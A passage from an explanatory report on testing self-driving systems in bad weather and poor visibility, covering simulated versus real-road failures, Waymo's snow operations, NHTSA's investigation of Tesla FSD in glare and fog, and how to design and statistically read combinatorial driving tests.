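The conditions that changed the steering most on the recording did lead to failures, but among the rest, a larger change did not always mean a worse drive. Raindrops changed the steering by a typical 51° at the wheel, yet the car completed its route, while glass blur changed it by about 27° and the car failed three times. Errors to the left and right partly cancel, but a small error that is always in the same direction takes the car steadily off course. Glass blur seems to have caused this steady kind of error. Even in the glass-blur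 drive that the car completed, it was on average 1.29 m from its normal path.

Across all camera effects and strengths, the change on the recording had a moderate rank correlation (0.56) with failure on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst settings on the recording were among the five worst on the road. This lack of overlap is less serious than it seems, because there were only enough drives for about one per setting. Each setting's failure rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, and dozens of settings tie for worst.

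The lidar results were even harder to predict. One way of randomly thinning the lidar points lost 26% of the original detections on average, yet the car completed its route even with the thinning at full strength. Simplified rain lost only 9%, but the car failed at all three strengths. The researchers noticed that parked vehicles sometimes disappeared from the detections for a moment and then came back. Such gaps barely change the average, but the planner has to react to each one.

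The road results also don't show which simulator to trust. In the group's earlier study, which used much the same image filters, the snow filter made DAVE-2 fail most of its drives in one simulator and almost none in another. On the real car, the snow filter caused no failures, which is close to the second simulator's result. False colour caused three collisions, which looks more like the first. Each result comes from a separately trained network, so these similarities are weak evidence for either simulator.

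### Real mud, water and glare

For the last 30 drives, the researchers trained a second version of DAVE-2. They gave it the original images plus one altered copy of each, with a randomly chosen effect and strength. Both versions then drove the full 450 m street three times in each condition:

| Condition | Original network | With altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed |
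| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

(The paper also lists heavy cloud among the conditions but gives no results for it.)

Tests with artificial glare had predicted the original network's trouble with real glare, in which all three drives ended in collisions, two of them within the first 14% of the route. The network had coped with artificial raindrops at full strength, so a developer who relied on that test would have cleared it for rain, but real drops ended every drive after 35–61% of the street. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the drives with artificial effects covered a shorter stretch with two of the street's three bends, and the network might have failed with artificial drops on a longer route.

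The second version has produced the most encouraging road result so far for training on varied appearances. It completed all 12 drives in bad conditions, even though the artificial effects look only roughly like the real ones. The original completed one in 12. In ordinary weather, the second version also stayed slightly closer to the normal path (1.02 m away on average, against 1.18 m for the original).

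Twelve drives is a small sample, however. A network that succeeded 78% of the time would complete 12 in a row about once in 20 attempts. Each condition had only three drives, and a network that succeeded just 37% of the time would complete three in a row equally often. The second network also trained on about twice as many images, and there was no third network with the same amount of extra training on unaltered images for comparison.

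The more serious limit is that the researchers trained and tested on the same street, collecting the training data in autumn and testing in winter. Parked cars had moved and the season had changed, but the bends and buildings were the same, and recent planners score well partly because they are tested in places they have driven before. The experiment is therefore good evidence about mud and glare on a familiar street, but not about driving in a new landscape.

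### Why a simulated failure may not recur, and a real one may not show up

A simulated test can be too harsh because its images are inaccurate, as probably happened with the least realistic of Baresi and colleagues' repainted scenes. It can also be too harsh because it leaves out equipment that a real car would use, such as wipers that clear rain, headlights that light the road, and a camera that shortens its exposure when the sun comes into view.

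Filters can also make a test too mild because most of them alter a finished image, after the camera has chosen its exposure and adjusted its colours. Darkening the image doesn't add the noise a camera produces at night, and painting a bright disc on it doesn't make the camera underexpose the road. Filters also don't change the tyres' grip.

Maps and additional sensors change which failures are possible. Autoware Mini had a map and precise positioning, so it didn't need to see the edge of the road, and most of its failures were collisions with obstacles. DAVE-2 had no map, and it also swung too wide, turned too sharply, or steered so erratically that the drive couldn't begin. On a snow-covered road, a map could supply the lane that the camera can't see, though it wouldn't show a new snowbank. A large failure rate for a camera-only agent in simulated snow therefore can't be assumed to apply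 to a robotaxi with lidar, radar and a detailed map.

An operator can also decide not to run its cars at all. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, citing forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so the pause alone isn't evidence that the cars couldn't see in the rain. But NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026), an AI-assisted report, links the pause to the previous week, when Waymo cars stalled in heavy rain. San Francisco is one of the company's most familiar cities, and its cars carry all three kinds of sensor.

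### Robotaxis in snow

Waymo has published the fullest account of how a robotaxi company prepares for a new climate. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company says that its cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that snow is the next step. It treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to ice.

Waymo reports "tens of thousands of miles" of driving in snowy conditions, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Its engineers also test the car by making it lose traction on ice on closed courses and by simulating rare events, such as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. The company says that heaters and cleaning systems keep the sensors clear, and that the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road and slows the car when it detects less grip.

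These are the company's own claims, and the account gives no success rates, crash counts or numbers of human interventions in snow. It mentions guidelines for when the cars will operate in local conditions but doesn't give the thresholds, so readers can't tell whether the service would stop at the first heavy snowfall or drive through it.

Robotaxi service has since begun in snowy cities, but too recently to test the claims. Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, reports that Waymo was to open Denver rides to selected users of its app on 1 September 2026 and add more users on a rolling basis. San Diego and Tampa opened at about the same time, bringing Waymo's total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Kast and Grainer (2026), in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*,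 report that Waymo began fully autonomous tests there in October. Tesla is also bringing its robotaxis to the Detroit area, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026).

Denver's public service hasn't yet operated through a winter, and Detroit's driverless tests are only two months old. By spring, the number of days each company suspended driving would be at least as informative as its crash record. A company that drove on 20 of 25 snowy days would have shown more about its ability to drive in snow than one that drove on five, even if neither crashed.

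### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The best official evidence on camera-only driving in poor visibility comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras to steer, brake and accelerate while a human supervises.

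NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

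The alleged defect is in the Tesla program that is supposed to notice when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, this program either missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

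Tesla began work on an improved version of the warning program in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company said that a technique called "direct photon counting" removes the effect of glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings before ordinary image processing. That could preserve detail that processing discards, but it couldn't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum value.

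In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how often the warning program raises false alarms or misses a real problem. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Finally, it asks whether certain public statements are accurate, including a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

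Tesla's 24 answers were originally due on 12 August. The latest official document, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extends the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The analysis still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no recall and no finding of a defect. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

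### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, while Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar. The argument for using several sensors is that they fail in different conditions, so radar may still detect a stopped lorry that a camera misses in glare.

The case for using only cameras is partly about cost and partly technical. WJR notes that Tesla is betting that cheaper cars will make large robotaxi fleets affordable. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese article, summarises Musk's technical argument that sensors sometimes contradict each other and that the resulting confusion is riskier than relying on one kind.

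Suppose, for illustration, that in glare a camera misses one stopped vehicle in 100 and a radar misses one in 20. If the misses are independent and the car brakes whenever either sensor detects something, the car misses only one stopped vehicle in 2,000. But if the camera also raises one false alarm per 1,000 km and the radar raises ten, the car brakes unnecessarily about 11 times per 1,000 km, which can also cause crashes. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect something has few false alarms but misses about 6% of stopped vehicles, more than with either sensor alone. Musk's objection therefore describes a real engineering problem, but it isn't a general argument for removing the radar, because a good system can weight the sensors according to conditions, giving the radar more weight when the sun is shining into the camera.

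The investigation doesn't settle the dispute, because all nine crashes involved a camera-only system and there is no other system to compare it with. A camera-only car that detected that its view was poor and slowed down in time might also have avoided them. The agency has asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't reveal what the document found. Lidar isn't enough by itself either, since the lidar system in the Passat collided at all three strengths of simplified fog.

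Comparing Tesla's crashes with Waymo's wouldn't help much either, because the two also differ in their maps, their routes and whether a human supervises. A paired test would be far better, with the same cars on the same roads and the radar on or off. Tesla may have data from something similar. NHTSA has asked for any validation in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone, and for comparisons between versions.

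### Crash rates in rare weather

A fleet's overall crash rate could in principle show whether its cars cope with snow, but only if they drive in it often. If snow makes up a share s of a fleet's miles and a mile in snow is k times as dangerous as any other, then

overall rate = rate without snow × (1 + s(k − 1))

If one mile in 1,000 is driven in snow, and those miles are ten times as dangerous, the overall rate rises by only 0.9%. Nobody would notice a rise that small amid ordinary month-to-month variation. Waymo had driven "tens of thousands" of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles, a ratio of less than one to 1,000.

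Counting only the snowy miles removes the dilution but leaves too little data. If a fleet has no crashes in n miles, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, at 95% confidence. For 50,000 miles, that is about one crash per 17,000 miles. If the same fleet had one crash per million miles in good weather, snow could be up to about 60 times as dangerous even though the fleet had no crashes in the snow.

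The miles are also a selected sample. An operator that suspends service in the worst storms has a crash rate "in rain" that covers only the milder ones. A robotaxi that stalls in a flooded street has failed to drive, but the crash rate doesn't change unless something hits it. With a supervised system such as FSD, an alert human may take over in fog and prevent a crash the system would have had.

For Tesla, even the count of crashes is uncertain. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes should be compared with the distance that FSD drove in glare, fog and dust, rather than with the number of vehicles, 3.2 million. The agency has requested Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer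 wouldn't provide a crash rate for fog.

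## How should a test of visual diversity be built and read?

Real fleets drive through fog and snow too rarely to give a useful crash rate for either, but a simulator can produce both on demand. The results depend on which conditions the developer chooses, how many drives are run in each, and what counts as a failure.

A test plan for an agent that drives on unpaved tracks could combine the four landscapes of the 2021 benchmark with four kinds of weather (clear, overcast, rain and fog) and three heights of the sun above the horizon (60°, 30° and 10°). That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 conditions. At 100 one-minute drives per condition, the test takes 80 hours of simulated driving for each agent.

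### Covering every pair

A smaller set can still include every pair of levels, such as desert with fog, or rain with a low sun. There are 40 pairs: 16 of landscape and weather, 12 of landscape and sun height, and 12 of weather and sun height. Each condition contains only one pair of landscape and weather, so no set smaller than 16 can work. These 16 conditions are enough:

| Landscape | Clear | Overcast | Rain | Fog |
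|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 60° | 30° | 10° | 10° |
| Plateau | 30° | 60° | 10° | 10° |
| Desert | 10° | 10° | 60° | 30° |
| Snowfield | 10° | 10° | 30° | 60° |

Every row and every column contains all three sun heights. Sixteen different conditions picked at random would cover only about 31 of the 40 pairs on average.

The reduction grows with the number of factors. Adding the sun's direction (ahead, behind, left or right) raises the full set from 48 to 192 conditions, but 16 well-chosen conditions still cover every pair. Programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), can generate such sets. If some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snowfall in a hot desert, the set has to cover the remaining pairs without them.

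*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, counts pairs of levels as well as single levels because failures often come from interactions. But some failures need three factors at once. For example, an agent might brake for a long tree shadow across the track, which requires trees, a clear sky and a low sun. The table includes each pair of these: a clear forest with a high sun, a forest with a low sun in rain and fog, and a low sun under clear skies in the desert and snowfield. The agent could still pass all 16 conditions because none combines all three.

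With only three factors, covering every triple means running all 48 conditions. A developer can run fewer by starting with the 16 and adding the few triples that are likely to be difficult for physical reasons, beginning with the clear forest at 10°. If the agent fails in one of the 16, the developer can change one factor at a time to find the cause. After a failure in the forest in low-sun rain, for example, the developer would test the same forest in rain under a high sun and in dry weather under a low sun.

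A test can also cover every pair of levels when the levels are poorly chosen. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the objection that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful. One simulated forest with one track can fill the whole "forest" row, but an agent's results there give little evidence of how it drives in other forests, so each landscape needs several tracks.

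### Taking the levels from a standard

"Rain" and "fog" need numbers before anyone can repeat the test. A good source is the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which it is meant to work. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, sets out how to describe an ODD and requires developers to compare their test scenarios with it. Its British forerunner, written by Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, offers concrete levels:

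| Property | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light (under 2.5 mm/h), moderate (to 7.6), heavy (to 50), violent (to 100), cloudburst (over 100) |
| Falling snow | Light (visibility over 1 km), moderate (0.5–1 km), heavy (under 0.5 km) |
| Surrounding light | Day (over 2,000 lux), low light, night (under 1 lux) |
| Sun | Height in degrees; ahead, behind, left or right |
| Type of surface | Loose, segmented (such as cobblestones), uniform |
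| Surface condition | Icy, snowy, wet, flooded, standing water, contaminated, mirage |

BSI (2025), the British standards body, has since replaced this document with guidance on applying the ISO standard.

A test that specifies fog by a visibility distance also needs to state how it defines visibility. Khastgir defines it as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength, instead of the usual 2%. At a visibility of 100 m, an object 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast under this definition, compared with 14% under the usual one.

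The British list has no entry for deserts or forests, so test designers have to describe a landscape by its parts. A desert track, for instance, has a loose surface, no marked edge, little vegetation, and sometimes sand in the air. Listing these features takes more work than writing "desert", but it makes clear what differs from the training data.

The limits of the ODD should be tested separately. ISO calls for testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise combines coverage of pairs or triples with tests at the edges of each range. A system meant only for light rain should be tested in rain of 1 mm/h, 2.5 mm/h and perhaps 10 mm/h. In the heaviest rain, it should either end the drive safely or refuse to start.

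### Holding out a landscape

Whether any of these conditions is unfamiliar depends on the training data. In leave-one-landscape-out testing, the developer trains four agents of the same design, each on a different three of the four landscapes and with the same amount of data. All four then drive in every landscape. Three of them know the desert and one doesn't, so

gap in the desert = average score of the three agents trained there − score of the fourth

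Suppose the three agents average 80% in the desert and the fourth scores 45%. The desert's own difficulty doesn't inflate this 35-point gap, because all four agents face the same desert. Each agent also needs several training runs, since Codevilla and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change success rates greatly.

One way a held-out landscape can leak into development is through pretraining. Gerstenecker and colleagues allow developers to pretrain their models on any outside data before testing them on Fail2Drive, because tracing all of a large model's training data is impractical. The rule is sensible, but an encoder trained on web images has almost certainly been trained on pictures of deserts. Holding out deserts then means only that the agent has not been trained to drive in them.

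Repeated tuning is harder to spot. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 70% in the desert, and tests each on 100 drives. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 79% on average, by luck. Publishing that score as the held-out result overstates the agent's success rate by about 9 points, even though no desert image entered the training data. The developer should choose between versions using another landscape, such as the snowfield, and run the desert test once at the end.

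### Separating sight from grip

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, tested friction and visibility first separately and then together, in CARLA. In their system, a vision-language model examines the front camera image every two seconds and reports the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. A conventional controller then adjusts its speed and following distance. The researchers compared it with a similar controller whose limits always assumed a dry road and a clear view:

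| What changed | Test | Fixed limits | Adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Snowy road, no other car | 33% | 100% |
| Visibility | Following a car by day, in fog and at night | 100% | 100% |
| Both | Car ahead brakes; wet road, heavy rain, night | 94% | 100% |
| Both | Car ahead brakes; snowy road, clear night | 50% | 100% |

The first row is good evidence that low grip alone can cause failures and that slowing down prevents them. The controller with fixed limits slid out of its lane in bends because it drove too fast for the snow.

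The second row doesn't show that fog is harmless. The controllers received their lane position and the distance to the car ahead as measurements, and only the vision-language model used the camera, so fog couldn't make the controllers lose track of the road. Following a car at constant speed is also an easy task. The adaptive controller did respond to poor visibility, increasing its average following distance from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night.

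Yang and colleagues conclude that adapting to friction and adapting to visibility are complementary. The evidence for adapting to friction is strong. On snow, a version that adapted only to friction completed all 18 runs, while one that adapted only to visibility completed half. The evidence for adapting to visibility is a single failed run on the wet road, where the friction-only version completed 17 of 18 runs and the visibility-only version completed all of its runs.

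CARLA has no snow-covered road surface, so Yang and colleagues laid a snow texture over the road and lowered the tyre friction separately. This lets a test vary the road's appearance and grip independently. A test could use a white road with dry grip to isolate vision, or a grey road with the grip of snow to imitate black ice, which a camera may not reveal. They ran neither combination. The test plan above should first run all 16 conditions with the same grip, then repeat the snowfield and rain conditions with realistic grip.

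### How many drives

If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 drives, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true success rate could be roughly 6 points higher or lower. Halving the margin takes four times as many drives.

Paired drives make better use of the same number of runs. Weather and sun height can change while the track, starting point and traffic stay the same, so each drive in fog can have a twin in clear weather. (A change of landscape allows this only if the developer repaints the same terrain.) Suppose 100 such pairs turn out as follows:

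| | Succeeds in fog | Fails in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in clear weather | 75 | 15 |
| Fails in clear weather | 3 | 7 |

The success rate falls from 90% to 78%, a drop of 12 points. Only the 18 pairs with different results carry information about the fog. If fog made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 is then

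p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.008

The four numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 18 tosses, and the factor of 2 allows for a split in either direction. If the same 200 drives had used unrelated tracks, p would have been about 0.02. Even with pairing, the 95% range for the drop is wide, roughly 4 to 20 points.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Ten repeats on each of ten tracks provide less evidence than 100 different tracks, because a difficult bend can cause the same failure ten times. For example, the 33% success rate on snow in the friction test represents 6 of 18 runs, but those runs covered only six combinations of map and speed, each repeated three times. The car succeeded every time at the lowest speed on each map and failed every time at the higher speeds. The repeats added little information, and testing at slower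 speeds would have given a higher success rate.

Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. If no condition truly affects performance and the developer tests all 48 at the 5% level, an average of 2.4 (48 × 0.05) will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 91%.

Mallak and Maalouf correct for this with Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/48 ≈ 0.001, the next with 0.05/47, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The 12-point drop in fog (p = 0.008) would not pass if it were the smallest of 48. With 200 pairs and the same proportions (30 against 6), p would be about 0.00007, which would pass. It therefore makes sense to choose a few main comparisons before the test and give them more drives, instead of spreading the drives thinly over every condition.

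### What an average hides

Two invented agents show why a single success rate isn't enough:

| Agent | Forest | Plateau | Snowfield | Desert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 74% | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| B | 98% | 97% | 95% | 10% | 75% |

Agent A is mediocre everywhere, while Agent B is useless in the desert but probably the better choice for a forestry company. Real averages can hide failures too. Mallak and Maalouf's summer-trained BLIP-2 agent averaged 88.5%, but it failed almost 40% of its drives in one condition.

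Publishing the lowest score next to the average helps, but the lowest score is partly luck. If an agent's true success rate is 90% in each of 48 conditions, and it makes 100 drives in each, its worst result will typically be around 83%. A developer who sees a low score should repeat that condition with new drives before trying to explain the score.

Averages of driving quality can also mislead when failed runs end early. On snow, the controller with fixed limits stayed within about 5 cm of the lane's centre on average, against 20 cm for the adaptive one. But the fixed-limit controller's failed runs ended as soon as the car left the lane, so most of its measurements came from the easy stretch before the slide. Such averages should cover only the part of the route that both agents completed, and the success rates should appear beside them.

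### When slowing or stopping is correct

A test can penalize an agent for driving cautiously. ISO gives the example of a system with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. That system could fail a time limit based on dry drives because it keeps to its rain limit. Under the standard, a system about to leave its ODD should also hand over to a human, switch to a reduced mode or bring the car to a safe stop. If the success rate counts only arrivals, a safe stop gets the same score as a crash.

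One way to set a fair speed limit is to require that the car can stop within the distance it can see:

v·t + v²/(2μg) ≤ d

Here t is the reaction time, d is the distance at which an obstacle becomes visible, and the second term is the braking distance at speed v with friction μ. With t = 0.5 seconds and d = 50 m, the highest safe speed is about 88 km/h on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and 47 km/h on packed snow (μ = 0.2). If fog cuts d to 25 m, the limit on snow falls to about 32 km/h, so an agent that slows to 30 km/h in those conditions is driving well.

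A test must also penalize unnecessary caution, or an agent that never moves would get a perfect safety score. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% more slowly when the scene contained harmless distractions, such as roadworks in another lane, although their scores stayed high. A test should therefore record speed and include scenes where slowing down is unnecessary, such as a shadow across an empty track.

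To decide whether an agent was right to stop, the developer has to know whether the drive was possible. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) says that critical test cases must not be impossible for the vehicle to handle. Fail2Drive's rule-based expert provides such a check, but it drives from the simulator's data, so a visual test also needs a person to drive the same route using only the agent's camera images:

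| Expert with simulator data | Person with camera images | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Complete the drive at a safe speed |
| Succeeds | Cannot see enough to drive | Stop safely |
| Fails because the route is impassable | Any result | Stop safely, or the developer removes the test |

The person's result is only a guide, since an agent with lidar or several cameras may detect things that one camera image doesn't show. For a single-camera agent, though, the middle row also affects how to score a drive that reaches the goal. An agent that crosses a whiteout at 70 km/h was lucky that nothing was in the way, so the test should count the drive as a failure.
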